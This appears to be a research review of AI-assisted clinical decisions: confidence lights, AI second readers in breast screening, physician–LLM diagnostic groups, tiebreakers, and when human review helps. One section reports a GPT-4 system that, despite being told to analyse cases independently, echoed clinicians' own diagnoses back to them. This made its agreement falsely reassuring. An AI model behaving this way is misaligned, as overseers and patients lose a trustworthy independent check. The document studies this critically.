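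The registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how the light's color is set. Three models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each produce a confidence rating for the recommendation, and a program averages the three ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

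Physicians with the light and the accuracy figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning. This is evidence that a warning can improve decisions made with an AI, though the effect could be as small as a point or two.

The trial cannot show whether the three models caused the benefit, because the treatment group got both the accuracy figure and the light. The accuracy figure, which is the same in every case and requires no second model, may have been enough to make physicians more careful. The light could also have worked only as a reminder, since it turns orange or red unless all three models report complete certainty. Testing the accuracy figure and the light in separate groups would show how much each contributes. Another group with a light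 that was always orange would show whether the models' ratings add anything to a general warning.

The AI's advice was also wrong in three of the six cases, far more often than it would be in practice. If the whole gain came from those three cases, the average gain of 7.6 points over all six is equivalent to 15.2 points on each of the three. If the AI were wrong in only one case in ten, the average gain would then fall to about 1.5 points.

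The gain could even vanish, because a red light on a correct recommendation may lead a physician to abandon it. Suppose the warnings raised scores by 17.2 points where the advice was wrong and lowered them by 2 points where it was right. The average gain in the trial would still have been 7.6 points. With one wrong recommendation in ten, the gains would come to 1.72 points per case and the losses to 1.8, so physicians would do no better with the warnings than without them. Reporting the scores separately for right and wrong advice would show whether the warnings do harm when the advice is right.

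The registered outcomes are diagnostic scores and do not include the physicians' confidence, so the trial cannot show whether the warnings reduced overconfidence. It also cannot measure whether the warnings prevented harm, because it used written cases that did not affect any patient's care.

### When all three models share the error

The light can warn a physician about a wrong recommendation only if at least one of the three models rates it as doubtful. The table below applies the registered rule to invented ratings, assuming ChatGPT answers 80% of the test questions correctly.

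| Recommendation | Three models' confidence | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and two models doubt it | 30%, 40%, 80% | 50% | Red |
| Wrong, and one model strongly doubts it | 40%, 90%, 95% | 75% | Red |
| Wrong, and one model mildly doubts it | 60%, 95%, 97% | 84% | Orange |
| Wrong, and no model doubts it | 90%, 90%, 96% | 92% | Orange |
| Right, and no model doubts it | 90%, 90%, 96% | 92% | Orange |
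| Wrong, and all three are certain | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

When all three models make the same error, the physician sees the same orange light and 92% as she would for a correct recommendation. If all three report complete certainty, she sees a green light. Averaging can also hide a useful warning, as in the third row, where the high ratings from two models offset the lower rating from the other. Showing the lowest of the three ratings would preserve that warning, but it would also produce more warnings about correct advice.

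The trial probably did little to test this weakness, because the researchers wrote the errors into recommendations that ChatGPT had generated. Models from other companies are more likely to share an error that ChatGPT makes by itself than one that a person planted, because ChatGPT's own errors may come from a gap in the medical literature that all the models trained on, or from a misleading detail in the case. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, also belongs to the same generation of OpenAI models as the ChatGPT-5.1 whose advice it was rating, so it is the least likely of the three to flag a mistake that ChatGPT made by itself.

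All three models also read the recommendation before rating it. Asking each model to diagnose the case first and then comparing the answers would come closer to an independent check, though it would not catch an error that all of them make.

A light that misses errors the models share can leave physicians no better off, even if they respond well to red lights. Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 wrong recommendations, and physicians without a light would catch 40. With the light, 50 of the 100 turn red, and physicians catch 35 of those. The other 50 show orange or green, and physicians who have come to rely on the light catch only 5. They still catch 40 in total, but 45 of the errors they miss now appear to have the backing of three more models.

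## Independent readings by clinicians and AI

Breast screening programs used independent checks long before they used AI. In many of them, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine every mammogram, a practice called double reading. Because screening covers whole populations, researchers can follow thousands of women afterwards and count the cancers that both readers missed.

### Double reading in breast screening

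Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If the two disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration. Some centers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) arbitrate only disagreements, while others also review women whom both readers want to recall, as Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

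*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms whose second readers did not know the first reader's decision. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second reading therefore found 13% more cancers and increased false alarms by 23%.

Arbitration removes some of the false alarms. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of disagreements at one British screening unit. Of the 815 women discussed at consensus meetings, 312 were recalled and 40 cancers were found. The other 503 went back to routine screening.

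The second reader also costs money. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* analyzes a program in which double reading cost €1,318,968 and single reading would have cost €1,135,445. Double reading detected 11 more cancers, at an extra cost of about €16,700 each. Six of the 11 were carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

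Many places are shorter of staff than of money. According to Warren and colleagues, Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and forecasters expect the shortfall to reach 40% by 2028. Most screening trials of AI have therefore tested whether it can do some of the radiologists' reading.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the largest of these trials. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection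 and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations had a single reader.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in the Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarizes.

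| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less screen reading. To test whether this let more cancers through, the researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher), so the result narrowly met the margin. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers (82 against 93), but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

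The gain in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found at screening or in the interval. With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been found within two years. Some would have appeared at a later screening round, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the woman.

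Two findings suggest that many of the extra cancers mattered. Lund University describes most of them as small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for carcinomas in situ. However, as Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are a more direct measure of harm prevented than the test scores in most studies of AI advice, but they are still an indirect one.

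The MASAI trial is good evidence that AI can replace much of the second reading of mammograms in a program like Sweden's, but it doesn't show that AI can replace the first. Jessie Gommers told The ASCO Post (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*) that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every examination.

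MASAI is not evidence for adding a second check to every AI decision, because the trial tested something close to the opposite. The AI group had fewer human checks than the control group, and the checks removed were on images the AI rated low-risk. A trial of an added check would give every woman's images to the AI and one radiologist, then randomly assign half of the women to a further independent reading. MASAI also changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Because the radiologists had the AI's marks, their readings were not independent checks on the AI.

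### An AI as the second reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The researchers also tested the AI as a third reader, sending any examination with a high enough AI score to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional double reading. That is evidence for an added check, although here the AI was checking the radiologists.

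Replacing a radiologist with an AI moves some of the work to arbitration, which rose by 38% in ScreenTrustCAD, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Warren and colleagues studied arbitration using the old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centers, 45,602 of whom remained after exclusions. They compared the decisions that two human readers had made at the time with an arrangement that combined the first reader's decision with that of an AI system from Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arrangements. The researchers had more than three years of follow-up, so they could also count cancers that appeared after the screening.

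The table shows what share of each kind of cancer each arrangement caught. "Before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her, and "after" uses the arbiters' decision.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
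| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer, correctly cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI and one person caught more than twice as many of the cancers that surfaced later as two people did. Arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage. The arbiters dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, 80 of which surfaced later. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of these women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, so an arbiter who examined the marked area would have found nothing there. The arbiters also dismissed the AI's false alarms in 2,307 of 3,124 cases.

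After arbitration, the two arrangements were about equally accurate. The AI halved ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53%. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would save 36% of reading time at one center and 44% at the other. The study used past cases, so it could not affect any woman's care, and the arbiters may have been bolder or more careful than in a clinic.

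### Groups of physicians and language models

A mammogram reader answers yes or no, but a physician diagnosing a new patient may have to choose among thousands of diseases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' and language models' diagnoses of such open-ended cases. They used 2,133 written cases (vignettes) from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practice on each other's cases. Physicians had already given 40,762 diagnoses for these cases. The researchers asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, to rank the five most likely diagnoses for each case.

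To combine the answers, a program matched each diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis received one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's past accuracy, then added them up for each diagnosis. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had solved only a few cases. Zöller and colleagues set the weights on a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

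Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, and a model with a weight of 1.4 lists them in the reverse order. Pneumonia scores 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 and embolism scores 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, so pneumonia ranks first in the combined list. If a second physician answers only "pulmonary embolism", embolism rises to 2.7 and moves into first place.

One physician combined with one model was more accurate than either alone. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician. The reason is that each side had answers that the other lacked:

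- **When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list**, a single physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model.
- **When a physician left it off**, a model had listed it 31% to 51% of the time.

Even so, physicians' and models' errors were far from independent. A physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% of those that the most accurate model missed. In about 24% of cases, the physician and that model both missed the diagnosis, compared with the 17% expected if their errors had been independent. A physician is still a better check on a language model than a second model is. When two models were both wrong, they listed the same wrong diagnosis first more often than a model and a physician did, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

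Adding physicians made the check even more effective. When a model missed the diagnosis, a group of five physicians identified it 55% to 65% of the time. The group missed only 22% of cases, and the models diagnosed 17% to 32% of those correctly.

The study used written vignettes rather than real patients. Someone had already chosen which symptoms and test results to include, and editors had checked that each case contained enough information to reach the answer. The editors may also have preferred instructive cases to ordinary ones. Zöller and colleagues think this may be why the physicians did worse than doctors do in practice, and they regard the gains as an upper limit. The physicians never worked in groups with the models, since the researchers assembled the groups afterwards from separate answers. The study did not examine treatment.

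The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and a more accurate model would leave physicians fewer mistakes to correct. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, a language model combined its assessment of each case with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 82% and 85% in two versions of this setup, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either version. The trial therefore shows that clinicians did better with the model, but not that the two together did better than the model alone.

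### A tiebreaker in place of advice

*Beyond AI advice*, led by Julian Berger, the second author of the vignette study, compares two ways of combining human and AI decisions. In the vote that Berger and colleagues call the hybrid confirmation tree, a second person breaks ties between a person and an AI. In the more usual arrangement, the AI advises a person, who then decides.

They tested it on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions. Four were medical, with dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists judging growths in the colon. In the others, people judged, for example, whether a video was fake, a hotel review was genuine or an offender would be rearrested. Every dataset included people who had judged cases without the AI and people who had judged them with its advice. For each case, the researchers took every pair of unaided people, made one of them the tiebreaker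 and calculated how often the procedure would have given the right answer.

The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gains in the four medical datasets ranged from 1.1 to 4.7 points. Explaining the advice narrowed the gap in some cases, but the tiebreaker procedure still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people without help were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time.

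The comparison somewhat favors the tiebreaker procedure, because it uses more people. Berger and colleagues report that the second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, though their table gives 20% for expert endoscopists. Adding the same extra staff to the advice procedure, for example to give a second opinion when the first person rejects the AI's advice, might have closed some of the gap. The results also depended on the tiebreaker's accuracy. When the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third of people, the procedure beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was, but it did worse than advice when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore keep its senior doctors for the disputed cases.

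Nobody acted as a tiebreaker in these datasets. A real tiebreaker would know the case was disputed and might take longer over it or guess which answer came from the AI.

### Higher accuracy with fewer AI errors caught

The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate on average but less accurate when the AI was wrong. In those cases, its accuracy was 11.9 points lower than that of people with the AI's advice and 17.2 points lower than that of people with no AI. When the AI was right, the procedure beat advised people by 10.4 points and unaided people by 15.9. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

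The disagreements show how this happens. The person and the AI disagreed in about 340 of 1,000 cases. The AI was right in 210 of these and the person in the other 130. The table takes these numbers and applies the rates that Berger and colleagues measured.

| Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Right with a tiebreaker | Right with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong (210) | 149 | 71 |
| AI wrong, person right (130) | 61 | 104 |
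| Total (340) | 210 | 175 |

People who received advice usually kept their own answer. They rejected 80% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected 66% of the right advice, so most of their success against the AI's errors came from a general reluctance to change their minds. The AI was right in most disagreements, so this reluctance often led them to reject correct advice. Tiebreakers had no first answer to defend, so they backed the AI far more often, whether it was right or wrong.

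These counts are approximate because different people worked with and without advice in four of the ten datasets, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often advice changed someone's mind. The table implies a larger loss when the AI was wrong than the 11.9 points they measured directly.

The choice between advice and a tiebreaker depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Per 1,000 cases, the measured differences imply that a tiebreaker gives about 80 more right answers than advice where the AI was right and 27 fewer where it was wrong. If accepting an AI error is more than about three times as harmful as overruling a correct AI, advice does less harm overall, even though it is less accurate.

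Berger and colleagues found that the tiebreaker procedure still detected a larger share of true positives than advice did in all ten datasets, because it corrected so many human misses. Its weakness is limited to the AI's own errors and matters most when those errors are rare, serious and concentrated in one kind of case. For example, an AI may do worse on images from a type of scanner that was uncommon in its training data. Warren and colleagues saw a hint of this with Siemens machines, which supplied only 0.9% of their AI's training images, though the estimate is based on 35 cancers. Such errors would barely change average accuracy, and a tiebreaker would correct them only when both people were right.

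A hospital that appoints a second person mainly to stop serious AI errors could order another test after any disagreement instead of taking a vote. By Warren and colleagues' figures, if every woman flagged by either the reader or the AI had gone for further tests, screening would have caught 65.4% of the cancers, including those that surfaced later, instead of the 49.2% caught after arbitration. That is about 117 more cancers, but also about 3,900 more false alarms, or 33 for each extra cancer. Many screening programs would reject that trade-off, but it could make sense where the extra test is cheap and a missed case is fatal.

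Both this rule and the tiebreaker procedure apply only to disagreements. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in about 230 of every 1,000 cases. In about 100 of those, the first person had independently given the same wrong answer, so neither method would have caught the error.

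## What people do with a second opinion

In most AI-assisted decisions, one person weighs the AI's answer, and sometimes another opinion, with no one else to settle disagreements. System designers can still choose whether advice appears for every case or only on request, and whether the person must record an answer before seeing the advice.

### A second opinion on every case

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which online workers decided whether movie reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's verdict shown beside each review. In the first experiment, with 428 people, a control group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other groups also saw another worker's verdict on every review.

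A second opinion from another worker made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong verdicts and more likely to reject its right ones. Both effects were stronger when the other worker disagreed with the AI more often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer to decide, and they became more confident in the decisions they got right.

Lu and colleagues attribute the disappointing accuracy largely to second opinions that contradicted the AI when it was right. Such contradictions are common when the AI is more accurate than the other worker. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the other worker is right 70% of the time and they err independently, they disagree on 380 of every 1,000 reviews, and the AI is right on 240 of those. If seeing a disagreement makes people drop the AI's verdict in an additional 10% of these cases, they correct 14 errors and introduce 24.

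In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants read that the second opinion came from another person and others that it came from another AI model. The results were about the same. Similarly, the label on the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment. Sorting movie reviews is very different from diagnosis, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a clinic, but the arithmetic of disagreement does.

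### Advice on request

People might do better if they asked for a second opinion only when they doubted the AI. Lu and colleagues' third experiment gave some of its 336 participants that option. Among everyone who had the option, including those who didn't use it, the pattern was similar to before, except that decisions did not take longer.

The result looked better among people who asked for a second opinion at least once. They accepted fewer wrong verdicts than similar participants in the control group without rejecting more right ones, but only where the second opinion agreed with the AI relatively often. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of whole groups, because people who ask for help may differ from those who don't in ways that matching misses.

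In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested advice given on request in a task closer to passport control, where people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the first of three preregistered experiments, 80 people saw the model's answer immediately on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half.

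Participants pressed the key to see the advice only 27% of the time. When they did, they tended to follow it, which helped when it was right. When they didn't press the key, they did better on the pairs the model got wrong and worse on the pairs it got right. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice was always shown.

In a second experiment, people always saw the model's verdict and could ask for a percentage showing how similar the two faces were. They were slightly able to tell when the advice needed checking, asking for the percentage on 20% of the pairs where the model was wrong and 12% of those where it was right. Because the model was usually right, about seven in eight requests still concerned correct verdicts. People who asked were less likely to follow the verdict afterwards, so they mostly doubted good advice.

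### Answering before seeing the advice

Requiring an answer first gives people a judgment of their own to compare with the AI's, but they may then refuse to change it. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with 50 physicians. They watched a video of an actor describing chest pain, answered four questions, saw or consulted GPT-4's advice and could then revise their answers. The actor was a white man for half of the physicians and a Black woman for the other half. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other.

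The physicians were therefore willing to change their minds, at least on one case with mostly helpful advice. The trial can't show whether answering first helped, because no group saw the advice first. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI either, so some of the improvement may have come just from reconsidering.

The largest gains came on a question about where to send the patient. At first, 12% of physicians chose the emergency department and 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. Many corrected their answer after seeing GPT-4's prepared one. When Goh and colleagues gave the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which could have confirmed the mistake for physicians consulting that version.

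Kokje and colleagues' final experiment shows what happens when a person and an AI make the same mistake. Its 86 participants judged some pairs of faces with no advice, some with the AI's verdict shown alongside, and some by answering first and seeing the verdict only if it contradicted them. When they answered first, their initial answers were right about 88% of the time. The figures below are derived from the paper's breakdown of errors.

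| Share of final answers that were right | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict shown only after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the AI got right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Pairs the AI got wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| All pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Both arrangements beat having no advice, and the small overall difference between them could easily be due to chance. The difference on cases the AI got wrong was statistically significant, though it comes from only 258 decisions in each column.

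The reason is partly logical. With two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with a wrong verdict must be right. On the pairs the AI got wrong, the advice therefore appeared only to people who had answered correctly, and could only mislead them. About 16% of them switched to the wrong answer. In 26% of the decisions on those pairs, the person's first answer matched the AI's error, so they got no warning.

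Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That fits their experiment with the key press, but it fits this one less well, since people here rejected correct verdicts less often when the advice came late, and the extra mistakes were ones they shared with the AI.

Participants also rated their confidence after each contradiction. They were more confident when they correctly kept their answer than when they made a mistake. But when they correctly changed their answer, they were no more confident than when they were wrong. People who have committed to an answer may therefore accept a correction without being fully convinced.

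### An AI that had seen the clinician's answer

Showing the AI's advice late keeps it from influencing the person's first judgment, but the person's judgment can still influence the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) found this problem almost by accident in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

In one trial, a customized version of GPT-4 compared its assessment of a case with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and 43 answered first. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The gap could be due to chance, although those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

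The unaided score of 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 clinicians who answered before the AI, not from a separate group, so their improvement to 82% includes the benefit of a second look. The trial gives two figures for the AI alone, 87% in its results and 90% in its abstract. The 90% is probably the median, 89.5%, while the other scores are means. Both figures are based on 30 AI answers, five for each case.

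Clinicians who answered before consulting the AI scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps afterward in 52 cases and lower in 12, or 8%. Eleven of the 12 declines were one point out of four, a difference so small that it may partly reflect the graders' judgment. Still, reporting only the average gain would have hidden these declines.

Clinicians who answered first pasted the case and their own answers into the AI together. The system was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the clinician's views. After the researcher running the sessions noticed something odd in the transcripts, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI had followed this instruction in 29 cases from each group, drawn from two of the six written cases.

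Each clinician listed three possible diagnoses, and the AI could list up to five. When the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases. When Everett and colleagues compared the same clinicians' diagnoses with lists the AI had written before any clinician answered, all three appeared in 3%. The gap was smaller for suggested next steps, at 52% against 24%.

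The sample is small, Everett and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the transcripts, and another language model judged whether two diagnoses matched. But the difference, 14 cases against one, is too large to attribute to chance. This doesn't prove that the AI's answers got worse, since a longer list can include the clinician's ideas and still rank the right diagnosis first. But a clinician who sees all her diagnoses on the AI's list will reasonably take that as support, when the AI may have copied them, so agreement loses most of its value.

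Even so, 97% of clinicians in the group that answered first agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. The survey can't show whether that confidence was excessive, but at least some of it probably came from the AI repeating their own diagnoses back to them.

Software can avoid this by sending the AI only the case and saving its answer before showing it the clinician's. This is more reliable than telling the model to ignore text it has already read.

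### Does human review lower accuracy?

Even a well-designed review may lead to worse decisions than the AI would make alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To combine results measured on different scales, they expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

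On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

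The benchmark is demanding because it uses whichever performer did better once the results are in, while someone setting up a clinic has to guess beforehand. When people and an AI perform about equally well, chance helps decide which one looks better, which probably makes the benchmark slightly too high. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the large loss where the AI was better.

The pattern has held for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on far fewer results. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers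 at each stage and used a model from another family for a larger audit, though they acknowledge that this model may make similar errors.

In August 2026 JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors. They argue that AI alone is likely to outperform both physicians and physicians using AI at five tasks, from taking a patient's history to managing chronic disease, and that keeping a person to correct errors will probably make results worse. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors exempt radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care.

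In an earlier trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians using it had a median of 76%. Everett and colleagues tested a redesigned system with the same cases and scoring, and clinicians finished between two and eight points behind the AI, depending on the workflow and on which figure for the AI one uses. This suggests that much of the 16-point gap was avoidable, although the redesign may not explain all of the improvement, since only 8% of the later trial's participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

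*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), a critique in the BMJ, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI flags it as probable cancer. The endocrinologist can accept the flag and risk an unnecessary biopsy, or override it, which means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and facing liability if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that regulators who rely on this clinician as a safeguard are shifting responsibility from the developers to someone already short of time.

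The JAMA article predicts that reviewers will overrule good advice, while the BMJ critique predicts that the pressures of practice will make them accept bad advice. Overruling too freely makes decisions less accurate, whereas approving everything leaves them as accurate as the AI's advice but takes some time and creates a false sense of security.

### When a reviewer is worth having

Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Review raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers:

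*c*(1 − *a*) > *s* · *a*, or equivalently *c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

To match the accuracy of an AI that is right 75% of the time, a reviewer has to be three times as likely to correct an error as to change a right answer to a wrong one. For the face-recognition model, which was right 92.5% of the time, the required ratio is 12.3. Kokje and colleagues' participants had a ratio of 11.9 when they saw the AI's verdict alongside the faces, and were slightly less accurate than the AI. When they saw the verdict only after contradicting it, their ratio was 14.4 and they were slightly more accurate than the AI.

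If the model were right 99% of the time and people behaved as they did in the second arrangement, they would correct 0.6 errors per 100 pairs but change 4.3 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy would fall from 99% to about 95%. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because people tend to follow more accurate systems more often. But a reviewer who improves accuracy today can lower it after an update makes the model more accurate, even if they review in the same way.

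The harm done by errors matters as well as their number. If accepting one of that AI's errors did ten times as much harm as overruling a right answer, the required ratio would fall from 99 to 9.9. The same reviewers would then reduce total harm while lowering accuracy by nearly four points. This is the strongest argument for human review of a highly accurate AI, but it depends on the AI's errors being more serious than the reviewers' errors. Either the AI or a reviewer could order an unneeded scan or miss a heart attack.

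The other argument for keeping physicians is that the experiments measured too little. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares tests of AI on medical reasoning to licensing examinations, which isolate one skill and leave out much of clinical practice. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that better scores on such tests may not lead to healthier patients, and cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved diagnoses and treatment plans on paper but not the rate of treatment failure. This is a good reason to doubt that AI alone would produce the gains in the JAMA article, but it doesn't show that adding a physician's review would produce them.

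In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, defended physicians by asking whether people with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. Patients may well prefer a doctor, and someone has to perform the physical examination and take responsibility. Those are reasons to have a physician present, but whether the physician should be able to overrule the AI on a particular question is a separate matter. On that matter, the chest-pain experiment is awkward for Whyte because nearly nine in ten physicians initially failed to choose the emergency department.

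A commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment* says review can protect patients only if the reviewer knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. Many clinics probably don't give reviewers enough time. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), heavy workloads leave little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings.

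Meeting all four would answer much of the BMJ critique but not the JAMA article, because a reviewer with time and authority can still overrule the AI at the wrong times. To avoid this, reviewers need to learn where the AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. When people received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, the combination of person and AI tended to beat either alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two. These results compare different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

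Another option is to divide the work between people and the AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when each handled different parts of the task, although this too is a comparison between experiments. A clinic could let the AI decide the kinds of case where it has a long record of beating clinicians, and have clinicians decide those where it has done badly or has no record.

To choose, the clinic would need its own estimates of *c* and *s*. It could have clinicians record an answer before seeing the AI's, record their final decision, and compare all three answers with what later happened to the patient. It could estimate *s* quickly, but an AI that is right 99% of the time makes only about ten errors in 1,000 cases, so a useful estimate of how many errors the clinicians catch could take years.

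## Checking an AI's answer against documents

A clinician who doubts an AI's answer can open the guideline, study or patient record that the AI cites. Someone wrote that document without seeing the AI's answer, so the clinician can use it to find errors in the answer. But the AI usually chooses which documents the clinician sees, so the check is only partly independent.

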